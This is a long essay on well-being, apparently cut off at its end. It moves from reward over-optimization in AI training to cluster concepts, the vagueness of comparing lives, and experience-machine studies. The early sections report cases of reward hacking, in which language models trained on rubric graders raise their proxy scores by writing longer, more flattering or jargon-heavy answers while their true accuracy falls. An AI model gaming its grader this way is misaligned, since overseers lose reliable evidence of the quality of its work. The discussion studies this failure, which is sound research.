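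Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, because independent, normally distributed noise would have left the gold score rising, as in the earlier calculations. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

In the experiment, the gold score was correct by definition, which leaves an important gap when the target is well-being. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure any mismatch between what human judges choose and what people really want. A hedonist and a list theorist would build different gold models, and a system could score perfectly on one and badly on the other.

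### Results since 2025

More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, if every comparison is relevant to every question, the gain cannot exceed about 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons or 5.2 with 300,000. Optimizing harder than the data supports brings no further gain and risks a decline. The theory also assumes that the true values of the answers are independent and normally distributed, so it leaves out the rare, extremely high-scoring failures that would matter most for well-being.

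Many developers now have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. The reward then depends on the grader's understanding of words, but over-optimization still occurs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical model whose score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. A science model lost 22 percentage points from its peak within 600 steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grader's score as the sum of true quality, the grader's biases and random noise. Training goes wrong when it increases the part due to bias, such as higher scores for long or flattering answers.

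*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a more severe case in legal reasoning. After training, a model's accuracy on 320 new questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also grown longer, with more citations and legal jargon. In a smaller test, the decline began early, with accuracy falling from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run while the proxy reward rose.

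The decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a proxy that overstates every answer by the same amount still picks the best one, and cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. Better measures also delay the decline. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), health and finance models trained on initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, but they held their gains much longer when researchers had repeatedly refined the rubrics using varied, excellent answers. This remedy requires examples that people can recognize as excellent. Such examples exist for medical advice, but people might not agree on which lives are excellent when those lives are unlike any so far.

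### Do language models already understand happiness?

Hibbard's objection looks much better now than it did in 2006. A current language model can easily explain why a galaxy of tiny smiley faces would contain no happiness, and it can discuss false smiles, pleasure drugs and the undetected deception in Parfit's example. Loosemore argued that the frightening scenarios assume a machine that treats its own conclusions as infallible, whereas an intelligent system would know its reasoning can fail and would take people's horror at its plan as evidence of an error. He expected systems to behave more safely when many weak constraints shape each decision, so that no single definition can cause disaster. Language models are closer to that description than to the rigid logical machines he criticized.

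But a system can know how people use a word without that knowledge guiding what it does. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* gives the example of primates that became intelligent enough to invent condoms. Evolution had selected their ancestors for reproductive success, but they never had the goal of maximizing it, so they couldn't have misunderstood that goal. Humans later learned what genetic fitness is, and most still don't organize their lives around it. A machine could likewise understand that people want more than smiles and still produce smiles, if its training had rewarded only smiles. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* could answer 141 questions correctly before training on a proxy led it to get them wrong. This fits the distinction between knowing something and acting on it, but it doesn't show whether the model still knew the answers.

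Designers could try to connect a system's knowledge of happiness to its motives by rewarding it whenever a language model judges that people are truly happy. The rubric experiments tested this approach on medical and scientific answers, and optimization still exploited the judge's weaknesses. A judge that ranks familiar cases correctly can still give its highest score to a rare bad one, as in the earlier example of drugged bliss. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example in which a language model's worst answer appears only 2% of the time but scores highest.

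A system could understand the word "happy" and care about using it correctly, yet still face cases for which people have no settled usage. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have taught a machine whether switching off her life support was killing, because nobody there had faced the question. Language models have a much richer record to learn from, including what philosophers have written about imaginary lives. But if people are divided about whether a blissful being without memory is happy, a perfect model of usage will reproduce the division. This leaves open whether any further fact could settle the case.

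Knowing how people use words can still help a system recognize a disputed case. HappyFaces programs had to discover from pictures alone that a label might refer to a face or a word. A language model can list several possible meanings of "make people happier" and predict where they will lead to different actions. It could then ask which meaning is intended, or choose an action that is acceptable under all of them, if its training rewards this caution more than a high happiness score.

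## Engineered lives and the limits of the concept of well-being

If someone designed a mind so that its pleasure, desires, understanding and relationships did not affect one another, there might be no fact about how well its life went. People formed the concept of well-being from lives in which these goods support each other, and it may not cover lives in which they don't. Even then, a life that is better than another in every respect is better overall, however anyone weighs the goods, so an optimizer could still rank many lives. Hedonists and others who think well-being has a definite nature expect there to be a fact about how well a life went in every case.

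### A mind with separate controls

When the music teacher learns a difficult piece, she enjoys it, wants to play more, and has something to share with her quartet. A hypothetical artificial mind has a separate control for each of these goods, so its designer can combine them in any amounts. Solving a problem doesn't please it, losing a friend doesn't sadden it, and it never comes to want what it enjoys.

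Some of these links may be impossible to cut without destroying the good itself. If a friend's death would make no difference to what the mind feels or wants, we might doubt that it ever had a friend. Even if every link could be cut, that alone wouldn't make the life hard to judge, because a mind with every control at its maximum would do well on all three theories. The hard cases are uneven ones, such as a mind in bliss that understands almost nothing and gets little of what it wants. A hedonist and a list theorist could agree on every detail of that life and still disagree about how well it goes.

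### Why some concepts have unanswerable cases

A cluster concept is based on several features that usually occur together, none of which is strictly necessary. Richard Boyd (1988) explains in *How to Be a Moral Realist* why such concepts can be useful in science. In what Boyd calls a homeostatic property cluster, the features occur together because some of them help produce the others, or because an underlying process maintains them all. For example, members of a species share much of their anatomy and behavior, and interbreeding helps maintain these similarities.

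Such clusters have borderline cases. While one species is splitting into two, some populations fall in between, and Boyd thinks that even someone who knew all the relevant facts might have no reason to assign them to either species. Biologists could invent a sharper definition, but it would hide how species evolve. It is more accurate to describe in detail how the intermediate population resembles typical members and how it differs.

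Boyd applies this account to human goods such as friendship, control over one's life and artistic expression, which support one another when people have them "in balance or moderation". Education, democracy and customs of mutual respect strengthen these links. Boyd mainly discusses moral goodness across a whole society, but says in a note that individual well-being probably has the same kind of definition. If so, this would explain why rival theories agree about real lives. They give the goods different weights, but the weights matter little while the goods rise and fall together. Boyd argues that in many of the imaginary cases philosophers discuss, the theories disagree about questions that have no answer.

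A designer of minds could also strengthen the links. Boyd compares morality to car design, in which economy, performance, comfort and durability can conflict but are compatible in moderation, and new technology lets engineers improve them all together. A mind improved in this way would clearly have a good life, however unlike a human it was.

### Well-being as a self-sustaining network

Michael Bishop (2012), in *The Network Theory of Well-Being*, turns Boyd's idea into a theory: a person has well-being when she is in a self-sustaining network of feelings, attitudes, traits and successes. His example is Felicity, who has a happy relationship, close friends, a sport she enjoys and a successful career. Her optimism helps her succeed at work, and success makes her more optimistic. Her friends' support makes her more trusting and generous, which makes her a better friend. The network must contain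 relatively many states that feel good, lead to good feelings, or matter to the person or her culture. It is stronger the wider the range of circumstances it can survive. Hedonism is approximately true on this view, because pleasant feeling may be the best single sign of a strong network.

Bishop then imagines a series of people called Joy. The first is thriving, and each of the others has one fewer link than the one before. Neighbors in the series are almost equally well off, and the last Joy clearly has no network, but for some in the middle there is no fact about whether they have one. Even the last Joy may have fragments, states that could be important links in a network for someone like her, and these also count toward well-being. In the blog post *Feelin’ Groovy*, Bishop uses fragments to explain why Sam's life still goes well when Sam has all the right states by luck, with no causal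 links between them.

The engineered mind is a harder case than Sam because its design prevents the links from ever forming. Bishop describes a misanthrope, Arthur, who is constitutionally unable to thrive in friendships, so merely having a friend doesn't make him better off. By the same reasoning, the engineered mind's bliss might not make it better off, since the bliss could never support its other goods. That is hard to believe of any mind that feels intense pleasure. Bishop could reply that pleasures might still sustain one another, or that the mind would be much the same individual if someone reconnected its controls. Both replies are reasonable, but Bishop's theory doesn't include a limit on how much an individual can be redesigned before it becomes a different sort of individual.

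### How closely the goods are linked in people

Zambelli, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, used the Global Flourishing Study's data from 22 countries to study how its twelve questions relate. For each of the 66 pairs of questions, they estimated a partial correlation, which measures how closely the two answers are related among people who answer the other ten questions the same way. With all countries combined, 51 of the 66 correlations were clearly positive, and none was clearly negative.

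The partial correlations are much smaller than the simple ones:

| Pair of answers | Simple correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual happiness and life satisfaction | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Life satisfaction and finding one's activities worthwhile | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Mental and physical health | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Usual happiness and contentment with relationships | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Life satisfaction and understanding one's purpose | 0.41 | 0.00 |
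| Life satisfaction and always promoting good | 0.34 | −0.01 |

Many of the goods therefore seem to be connected only through others. For example, people who understand their purpose are more satisfied with life, but this difference disappears among people who find their activities equally worthwhile and give the same other answers. Some goods are also more closely tied to the rest than others are. The other eleven answers account for 52% of the variation in life satisfaction, but only 20% of the variation in willingness to give up happiness now for more later.

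The links also vary greatly between countries, especially the link between mental health and life satisfaction. The average simple correlation between the answers is 0.22 in Egypt, 0.46 in the United States and 0.67 in Hong Kong. If the answers were normally distributed, the answers to two questions with Egypt's average correlation would rank a random pair of people in opposite orders about 43% of the time, compared with 27% for Hong Kong's. Which of two people's lives is going better would therefore depend on how one weighs the goods more often in Egypt than in Hong Kong.

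This fits the idea of a loose cluster, but it doesn't show that the goods cause one another, which Boyd and Bishop require. People answered all the questions in one survey, so a shared cause or a habit of giving high ratings could produce the same pattern. Zambelli and colleagues also warn that people in different countries may understand the questions differently. Padgett and colleagues report that two further waves of the study are complete, which should improve the evidence because researchers can now follow changes in the same people.

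### One word, several standards

The meaning of "well-being" may vary even when people talk about the same human life. Anna Alexandrova, in *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, argues that which goods count, and how much of them a person needs to be "doing well", depend on who is asking and why. In Alexandrova's example, a stranger sees a woman called Masha fall on the ice and judges that she is well because she isn't badly hurt and can get home. A close friend, who wants to know whether Masha is depressed and whether she is fulfilling her hopes, judges that she isn't doing well. A social worker finds that she has money and people to rely on, and concludes that she is.

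Fletcher (2019), in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, agrees that the standard for doing well shifts, just as the standard for being tall is different for children and basketball players. But a person's height stays the same whichever standard applies, and Fletcher thinks the same is true of well-being. The stranger is asking about one aspect of Masha's well-being, and the social worker is checking resources that usually lead to it. If a philosopher pressed her, the social worker would hardly claim that money and support are all there is to living well.

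Fletcher's account seems to fit Masha's case better, since we can easily imagine the friend and the social worker agreeing once they explain what they meant. Neither view settles how well the engineered mind's life goes. If Alexandrova is right, a doctor might correctly say that the mind is doing well because it has no pain, but a designer choosing which minds to create has no established standard to follow. If Fletcher is right, we still need to know what well-being consists in before we can measure how much of it the mind has.

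Another possibility is that different kinds of beings need different theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think a single account applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, but some propose separate accounts for adults and children, or for humans and other animals. A separate theory for engineered minds would need its own basis, and there is no existing tradition of judging such lives.

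### Comparing lives on every weighting

Supervaluation is a standard way for philosophers to reason with vague terms. As John Broome explains it in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a vague term has many possible precise versions, and a statement that uses the term is definitely true if it is true on all of them. For well-being, each precise version could be a way of weighing the goods. One life is then definitely better than another if it is better on every weighting consistent with the concept of well-being.

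Suppose we score four lives from 0 to 10 on pleasure, desire fulfillment and objective goods, which include understanding and relationships. Each life's total is the weighted sum of its three scores, with weights that add up to 1. The table gives the totals for three weights on pleasure, with the remaining weight split equally between the other two scores.

| Life | Pleasure, desire, objective goods | Weight on pleasure 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
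|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ordinary life | 8, 7, 8 | 7.6 | 7.75 | 7.9 |
| Poor ordinary life | 2, 3, 2 | 2.4 | 2.25 | 2.1 |
| Blissful engineered life | 10, 1, 1 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Accomplished engineered life | 1, 10, 10 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

The good ordinary life is better than the poor one on every weighting, because it has more of each good. Which of the two engineered lives is better depends on the weighting. If *w* is the weight on pleasure, the blissful life scores 1 + 9*w* and the accomplished life scores 10 − 9*w*, so the blissful life is better exactly when *w* is greater than one half. If some admissible weights are above one half and others are below it, neither life is determinately better.

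The result depends on which weightings are admissible. If every admissible weight on pleasure were below 0.4, the accomplished life would be determinately better. Ordinary usage doesn't narrow the range much, because nearly any weighting fits ordinary lives, as it did for the program that learned happiness from examples. The rules for combining goods may vary too. If a life is scored by its weakest good, for instance, both engineered lives get 1 and the good ordinary life gets 7.

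### Indeterminacy, ignorance and incomparability

If the comparison between the two engineered lives is indeterminate, there is no fact about which weighting is correct, so no discovery could settle it. Ignorance would mean that a correct weighting exists but nobody knows what it is. For example, the correct weight on pleasure might be 0.6, which would make the blissful life better. Further argument could then help, and it would make sense to bet on the answer.

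The lives could also be incomparable, meaning that it is definitely true that neither is better and that they are not equally good. Broome discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French Forces. Sartre thought neither choice was better. Broome argues that the word "better" is just vague here, so it isn't definitely true that neither choice is better. Rabinowicz (2009) disagrees in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, and offers a formal model that allows both vagueness and incomparability.

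A small improvement can show that two lives are not exactly equal. If they were, any improvement to one would make it the better life. But raising the accomplished life's pleasure from 1 to 1.1 only moves the point where the order flips from 0.5 to about 0.503, so neither life is determinately better. Vagueness and incomparability both predict this result, so the test can't distinguish them. Broome prefers vagueness partly because it comes in degrees. As the accomplished life improves, it is better on more weightings, whereas incomparable options are all equally far from being better.

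### The realist reply

Hedonists can accept everything above about how people use the word "well-being" and still hold that the blissful life is better. People talked about water long before anyone knew what it was made of, and a liquid with a different composition wouldn't have been water even if they had called it that. Hedonists can argue that, similarly, people learned the word "well-being" from lives in which pleasure came with friends and success, but the pleasure was what made those lives good. The engineered mind only separates pleasure from the things that usually accompany it. On this view the correct weight on pleasure is 1, and anyone who finds the case indeterminate is mistaking their own ignorance for indeterminacy.

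Boyd's theory of reference supports part of this reply. On his theory, a word refers to a kind of thing if people's contact with that kind tends, over time, to lead them to say true things about it when they use the word. People can therefore talk about the same thing while defining it differently. Bishop, too, treats well-being as a real condition that common sense may describe imperfectly.

But a list theorist could say that people were in contact with the whole list, and a desire theorist could say that they were in contact with getting what one wants. Contact alone is therefore weak evidence about which of these goods the word refers to. Water also turned out to have a single chemical structure, and not every familiar category has anything comparable. Fried (2026), in *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, points out that people grouped fish together by superficial resemblance,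 although lungfish are more closely related to cows than to many other fish. Bishop concedes that well-being might not exist as a single condition. Boyd considers a similar possibility for morality, in which human goods form two or more stable combinations, each at the expense of something important. People who disagreed might then be following different combinations without realizing it, like Alexander's two learners.

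Hedonists don't need a theory of reference, because they can say that pleasure is good because of how it feels, whatever else it causes. That would settle the case if it were true, but list theorists deny that feeling is all that matters, and it is unclear whether intuitions about such strange lives could decide between the two views. Boyd also warns against treating every persistent disagreement as indeterminate, since some questions are just hard. The realist reply therefore shows only that there could be a fact about the engineered mind.

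### What an optimizer could still rank

An optimizer could still do a lot under indeterminacy. It could cure the music teacher's hip, because that improves her life on every weighting of the goods. It could also reject any design that is worse than another on every good.

Uneven lives can sometimes be ranked against balanced ones. If the admissible weights on pleasure run from one third to two thirds, each engineered life scores between 4 and 7, while the good ordinary life always scores at least 7.3. The ordinary life is then determinately better than both engineered lives, although neither of them is determinately better than the other. This ranking fails if pure hedonism is admissible, because a weight of 1 on pleasure gives the blissful life 10 and the ordinary life 8.

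An optimizer that needs a single winner has to choose a weighting, and a small difference in that weighting can reverse the result. With a weight of 0.49 on pleasure, it would choose the accomplished life by 5.59 to 5.41, and with 0.51 it would choose the blissful life by the same margin. If it were designing a whole population, that difference of 0.02 would determine whether everyone had the blissful life or the accomplished one.

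Choosing case by case can also produce a determinate mistake. Broome imagines that Sartre's student turns down a fairly safe journey to Britain to stay with his mother, then leaves the next day by a more dangerous route. Each choice may seem defensible, but together they leave him with a more dangerous journey than he could have had. An optimizer could likewise create the blissful life instead of the accomplished one, and later replace it with a life that scores 1, 9 and 9. The first choice is wrong if the weight on pleasure is below 0.5, and the second if it is above about 0.47. So on every weighting, at least one choice is wrong, even though there may be no fact about which. An optimizer that applied one weighting to both choices, even an arbitrary one, would avoid this mistake.

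## The experience machine and the reliability of intuitions about strange lives

Most people say they would turn down a lifetime of bliss in a machine, and philosophers long treated this as a refutation of hedonism. Experiments since 2010 have weakened that argument by showing that people's answers vary widely with the details of the story. But hedonists can't simply ignore such reactions, because every theory of well-being depends on judgments about particular lives, and we have no better evidence about extreme lives.

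### Nozick's machine

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a device that stimulates the brain so that its users seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. They choose two years of experiences at a time and, once in the tank, believe it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. In a 1989 version, the choice is for life.

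Nozick thought that we would refuse because we want to do things, not just to have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and according to Nozick there is no answer to the question of whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument against hedonism as an inference to the best explanation. Its steps are roughly these:

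1. If hedonism is true, only how a life feels from the inside makes it good or bad for the person living it.
2. Life in the machine would feel better from the inside than ordinary life.
3. So if hedonism is true, most people would be better off in the machine.
4. Most reasonable people would rather live in reality, even if they set aside their duties to others.
5. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
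6. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
7. So hedonism is probably false.

The experiments mainly test steps 4 and 5. Step 6 needs its own defense, because most people could value something that isn't good in itself, as many value wealth.

### Very long lives

In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Roger Crisp imagines a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers it either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and die at 77, or the life of an oyster, which will feel only a mild, drowsy pleasure but live for as many years as the soul likes.

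By Bentham's measure of length and intensity, the oyster's total pleasure must eventually exceed Haydn's. If Haydn's pleasure is on average 10,000 times as intense, this happens after 770,000 years. Kraut (2024) calls the claim that such an oyster would be better off than any human "McTaggart's thesis", after the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who accepted it. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

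Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986) compares two futures for one person. The Century of Ecstasy is a hundred years of life of extremely high quality. The Drab Eternity lasts forever and contains nothing bad, but its only good things are muzak and potatoes, so it is always just barely worth living. Parfit thought the Century would be better. Yet the Drab Eternity contains more total pleasure, because any fixed amount per day, however small, eventually adds up to more than a century of ecstasy.

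Hedonists could avoid these conclusions by giving later pleasures less weight. If each century of the oyster's life counted for 1% less than the one before, even an endless life would be worth only 100 times its first century, while Haydn's would be worth 7,700 times as much. But it's hard to see why the oyster's millionth century should count for less if it feels exactly like the first. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are better in kind, so that no amount of animal pleasure could equal the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual objection that a view is no longer really hedonism if it holds that something other than pleasantness makes a pleasure better.

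Length causes trouble for the other theories too. Suppose Parfit's immortal wakes each morning with a fresh wish for potatoes and has a dull friend to eat them with. The totals for fulfilled desires and friendship then also grow without limit, so desire theorists and list theorists who simply add up goods over time would have to prefer the Drab Eternity.

### What people choose

Felipe De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) reversed Nozick's question. Participants imagined a visitor telling them that their brain was in an experience machine by mistake. They could stay and forget the conversation, or "go back to [their] real life", as quoted in Ross's *A Response to The Experience Machine* (2022). One group learned nothing about that life. A second group read that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were a multimillionaire artist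 in Monaco. Each group had 24 participants. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, they were undergraduates who had not studied philosophy.

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014) reports a survey of first-year philosophy and marketing students. One group answered Nozick's 1974 question. Another read about Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Boris must choose permanently between life in the machine and life in reality, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say which choice was best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

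A later survey in *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) offered American adults a machine life that was "vastly more enjoyable" and free of illness. Some participants also read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

| Version | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 question | 79 | 16% |
| Already in the machine, with prison outside | 24 | 87% |
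| Already in the machine, with wealth in Monaco outside | 24 | 50% |
| Already in the machine, with no details of life outside | 24 | 46% |
| Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine | 77 | 55% |
| Own choice, vastly more enjoyable machine | 140 | 42% |
| The same, after family and friends have entered machines | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this explanation by noting that 84% chose reality in Nozick's case but only 13% in De Brigard's. The 13% comes from the prison version, though, and few people would leave any comfortable life for prison. The fairer comparison is with the 54% who chose reality when they were told nothing about their real life. Even that compares different groups of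 students, since De Brigard never tested Nozick's question. The groups were also so small that the Monaco version and the version with no details differ by only one person.

Another of De Brigard's groups read that life outside was "not at all like" their life so far, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith asked a similar question of a more varied sample in two countries, and 71% chose to stay. Smith also pointed out that leaving would mean losing everyone you know, so some of the apparent bias may be attachment to particular people. Weijers's later survey supports this, since far more people accepted the machine when their family and friends were out of reach anyway. This result doesn't favor any one theory, because list theorists would attribute it to the loss of real friendships and hedonists to the loneliness of life outside the machine.

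The share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points from Nozick's question to the one about Boris. Weijers tested intermediate versions and found that clearer wording added 16 points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a past split evenly between the machine and reality added another 12. Only this last step directly removes the status quo, so status quo bias may explain less of the original result than its critics suggest. In an earlier version of the Boris case, a similar share chose the machine (60% of 124 students).

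The 55% result gives hedonism little support. A split of 42 to 35 could easily be chance, and Weijers concludes that the case gives no strong evidence either way. Hedonism implies that everyone should have chosen the far more enjoyable life for Boris, but 45% didn't, even though neither life was the status quo. Those who chose the machine needn't be hedonists either. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, suggests that many people value both reality and pleasure but give more weight to pleasure. This would explain why De Brigard's participants chose the machine much more often over prison than over Monaco.

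Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill. The share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes, which may have made it less frightening. But the pill also leaves people in touch with the world, so a list theorist would have predicted the same increase.

Inglis (2021) tested a case closer to what an optimizer for pleasure might build, in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure without a simulated world. Only 5.3% of participants, at a Chinese university, called this a good future that we should want to achieve. But the question was about the future as a whole, so participants may have been judging its morality or beauty instead of how well its inhabitants' lives would go.

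### Why strange cases mislead

People often change a thought experiment without noticing. Weijers found that 34% of the participants who chose reality over Nozick's experience machine gave a reason that the thought experiment ruled out, such as a worry that the machine might not work properly. Another 10% seemed to exaggerate the scenario, for example by calling the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this second count is unfair, because Nozick himself gave the machine's artificiality as a reason for refusing it.

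Professional philosophers don't seem to do much better. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that they are not immune to such errors. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the non-philosophers misread or embellished the case. The philosophers' answers to different versions of the case were only slightly more consistent.

Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, explains intuitions as feelings that result when the brain rapidly and unconsciously compares a new situation with past ones. The closest match to a very short story is a real experience with many more features, including some that the story rules out. For most of us, the closest match to permanent bliss is probably heavy drug use, which ruins people's health and friendships. Our horror at it is a sound guide to real drugs, but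 may be a poor guide to bliss without those harms. Such an error is hard to detect by introspection, because we notice the feeling but not the comparison that produced it.

The long lives have the same problem. People who imagine the Drab Eternity probably imagine being bored, but boredom is unpleasant and Parfit's story contains nothing bad. The oyster can't be bored. No one can picture 770,000 years well enough for it to feel different from 770 million. If our reaction to the oyster would be the same at either length, it can't depend on the total amount of pleasure, which differs a thousandfold. Extremely intense pleasure is just as hard to imagine, since people can only recall their own best moments and try to imagine something better.

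Hedonists can also explain why people would value reality even if only pleasure were good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as their strongest reply to Nozick. People who constantly aim at their own pleasure tend to get less of it, because they can't lose themselves in a game or a book. Those who care about books, friends and the truth for their own sake will usually enjoy life more. We would therefore expect people to have these values whether or not hedonism is true, so the values are weak evidence against it. They aren't evidence for hedonism either, because a list theorist can say that we enjoy friendship and knowledge partly because we recognize that they are good.

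### Comparing two whole lives

Some comparisons remove the choice to plug in. Crisp (2006) describes a rich and pleasant life that includes love, a great novel and important discoveries, and a second that feels exactly the same but takes place in a machine. Eden Lin (2016) also recommends comparing lives that differ only in their connection with reality. Nobody has to leave home, trust a machine or abandon a family, so fear and status quo bias should have little effect on the judgment. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good, but most people seem to think the real one is better.

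Rowland tested this by changing the Boris case so that both lives would be equally happy. Of 81 participants, 73 chose the real life for Boris. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. The missing option matters less than it seems, because Rowland also asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. Participants who thought the lives were equally good should also have split about evenly between the two answers.

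A more serious objection is that choosing the real life in this comparison means giving up no pleasure, so even someone 99% sure of hedonism should choose it in case reality matters. Making the machine life slightly more pleasant would fix this. Suppose this person thinks that reality, if it matters at all, adds 10% to the value of a life. Its expected benefit is then 1% of 10%, or 0.1%. If the machine life were 1% more pleasant, this person would choose the machine, while a confident list theorist would still choose reality.

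Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise another doubt. In Crisp's example, the novelist and scientist who lives the real life benefits other people, so we may prefer that life because it is morally better rather than better for the person living it. Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, a case much like Parfit's undetected deception, partly avoids this problem. His family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him. He could be just as useful to his customers as one whose family and colleagues were sincere, yet most people still think his life is worse.

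These comparisons give fairly good evidence that most people think reality counts for something. They don't show how much it counts, and whether the best outcome on one theory is poor by the standards of another depends on how much. If reality made up only 1% of the value of a good life, a list theorist would lose very little in a world of blissful machines. To measure its weight, researchers must ask people whether they would give up pleasure for it, as Nozick's question does, and the answers to such questions have been the least stable.

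### Which theories lose their evidence

If our reactions to strange lives are worthless as evidence, no theory has much support at the extremes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that all theories of well-being, including hedonism, ultimately rest on reflective judgment. A hedonist who dismisses our preference for Haydn's life over the oyster's removes an objection, but gives no reason to think that the oyster's life is better. The claim that the oyster's millionth century is as valuable as its first is also a judgment about a life nobody has experienced. If there is no fact about how well some engineered lives go, we should expect our reactions to them to be unstable.

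Hedonism gains the most of the three theories from this doubt, because the best-known cases against it involve strange lives, such as life in an experience machine or as an immortal oyster. Its main support comes from ordinary experience, since anyone with a toothache can tell that pain is bad.

If intuitions about strange lives are unreliable, desire theory loses one of its attractions. Many philosophers adopted it partly because it seems to explain what is wrong with the experience machine, which leaves our desire to write a real novel unfulfilled. This explanation is incomplete, because the theory also implies that the machine would be good for the minority who want to enter it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, likewise questions whether desire theories escape Nozick's argument. But desire theorists could also set aside some awkward cases, such as John Rawls's brilliant mathematician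 whose strongest desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

List theorists can no longer use the experience machine as an argument against hedonism, but they can still use the deceived businessman. Undetected affairs and insincere friends are common enough that we can judge his life without imagining new technology or a new kind of mind. But people may add details to this example too. Real deceptions often come to light, so part of what we dislike about the businessman's life may be the misery we expect when he finds out.

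### What ordinary lives can decide

If only judgments about ordinary lives count as evidence, simple theories of well-being benefit, because philosophers added many of the complications to deal with unusual cases. Mill distinguished between kinds of pleasure to answer the worry about animal pleasures, and Parfit restricted desire theories to desires about one's life as a whole to deal with the case of an addict who has a lifetime supply of a drug. Without such cases, a theory with a single good can fit the evidence nearly as well as a more complicated one.

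Suppose that a life's true value is the average of its pleasure and its objective goods, that both are normally distributed and equally variable, and that they correlate at 0.62, as Margolis and colleagues found. Pleasure alone would then correlate at 0.90 with true value, and a hedonist would rank about 86% of random pairs of lives correctly. Most of the mistakes would involve pairs of lives with nearly equal value. People's judgments about how well others are doing are probably too rough to reveal these mistakes, so anyone who prefers simple theories would choose hedonism over the true theory.

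A theory that counted only objective goods would do as well, with the same correlation of 0.90 and the same 86%. The two simple theories would disagree about roughly 29% of pairs, and each would be right in half of those cases. In this example, simplicity is therefore a reason to prefer a theory with a single good, but not a reason to choose one good over the other.

If hedonism were exactly true, careful judgments about ordinary people could in principle reveal it, because hedonists would be right about every pair of lives that the theories rank differently. But the most informative pairs involve lives in which pleasure and other goods have already separated to some degree, such as those of a happy dupe and a miserable genius. Critics who distrust every judgment about such lives would have to discard these pairs too, and would be left with cases on which all the theories agree.

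It is more reasonable to trust intuitions gradually less as lives become less familiar. The most useful cases would then be real lives that are somewhat unusual, especially if the people living them can compare them with ordinary ones. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But these users meet other real people, so their satisfaction doesn't show that a solitary machine would be just as good. Experience may also change people's values, not only inform their judgments. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people were more likely to accept the machine if they were more interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed more often in the past week. Weijers did not correct for the large number of traits tested, so these links are tentative. If they hold up, the interest in virtual reality could reflect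 either a better understanding of simulated lives or a taste for them. The depressed participants may have been judging the life they wanted to leave more than the one the machine offered.

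## What a fully informed person would want

Desire theory roughly agrees with objective-list theory again if it counts only idealized desires, the ones a person would have if fully informed and thinking clearly. Informed people would probably want friends, understanding and achievement, which are the usual items on the list. But this agreement depends on what humans happen to be like, and philosophers have described people who could learn everything and still want something very strange. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone could know all the lives open to them well enough to choose among them.

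### An adviser who knows everything

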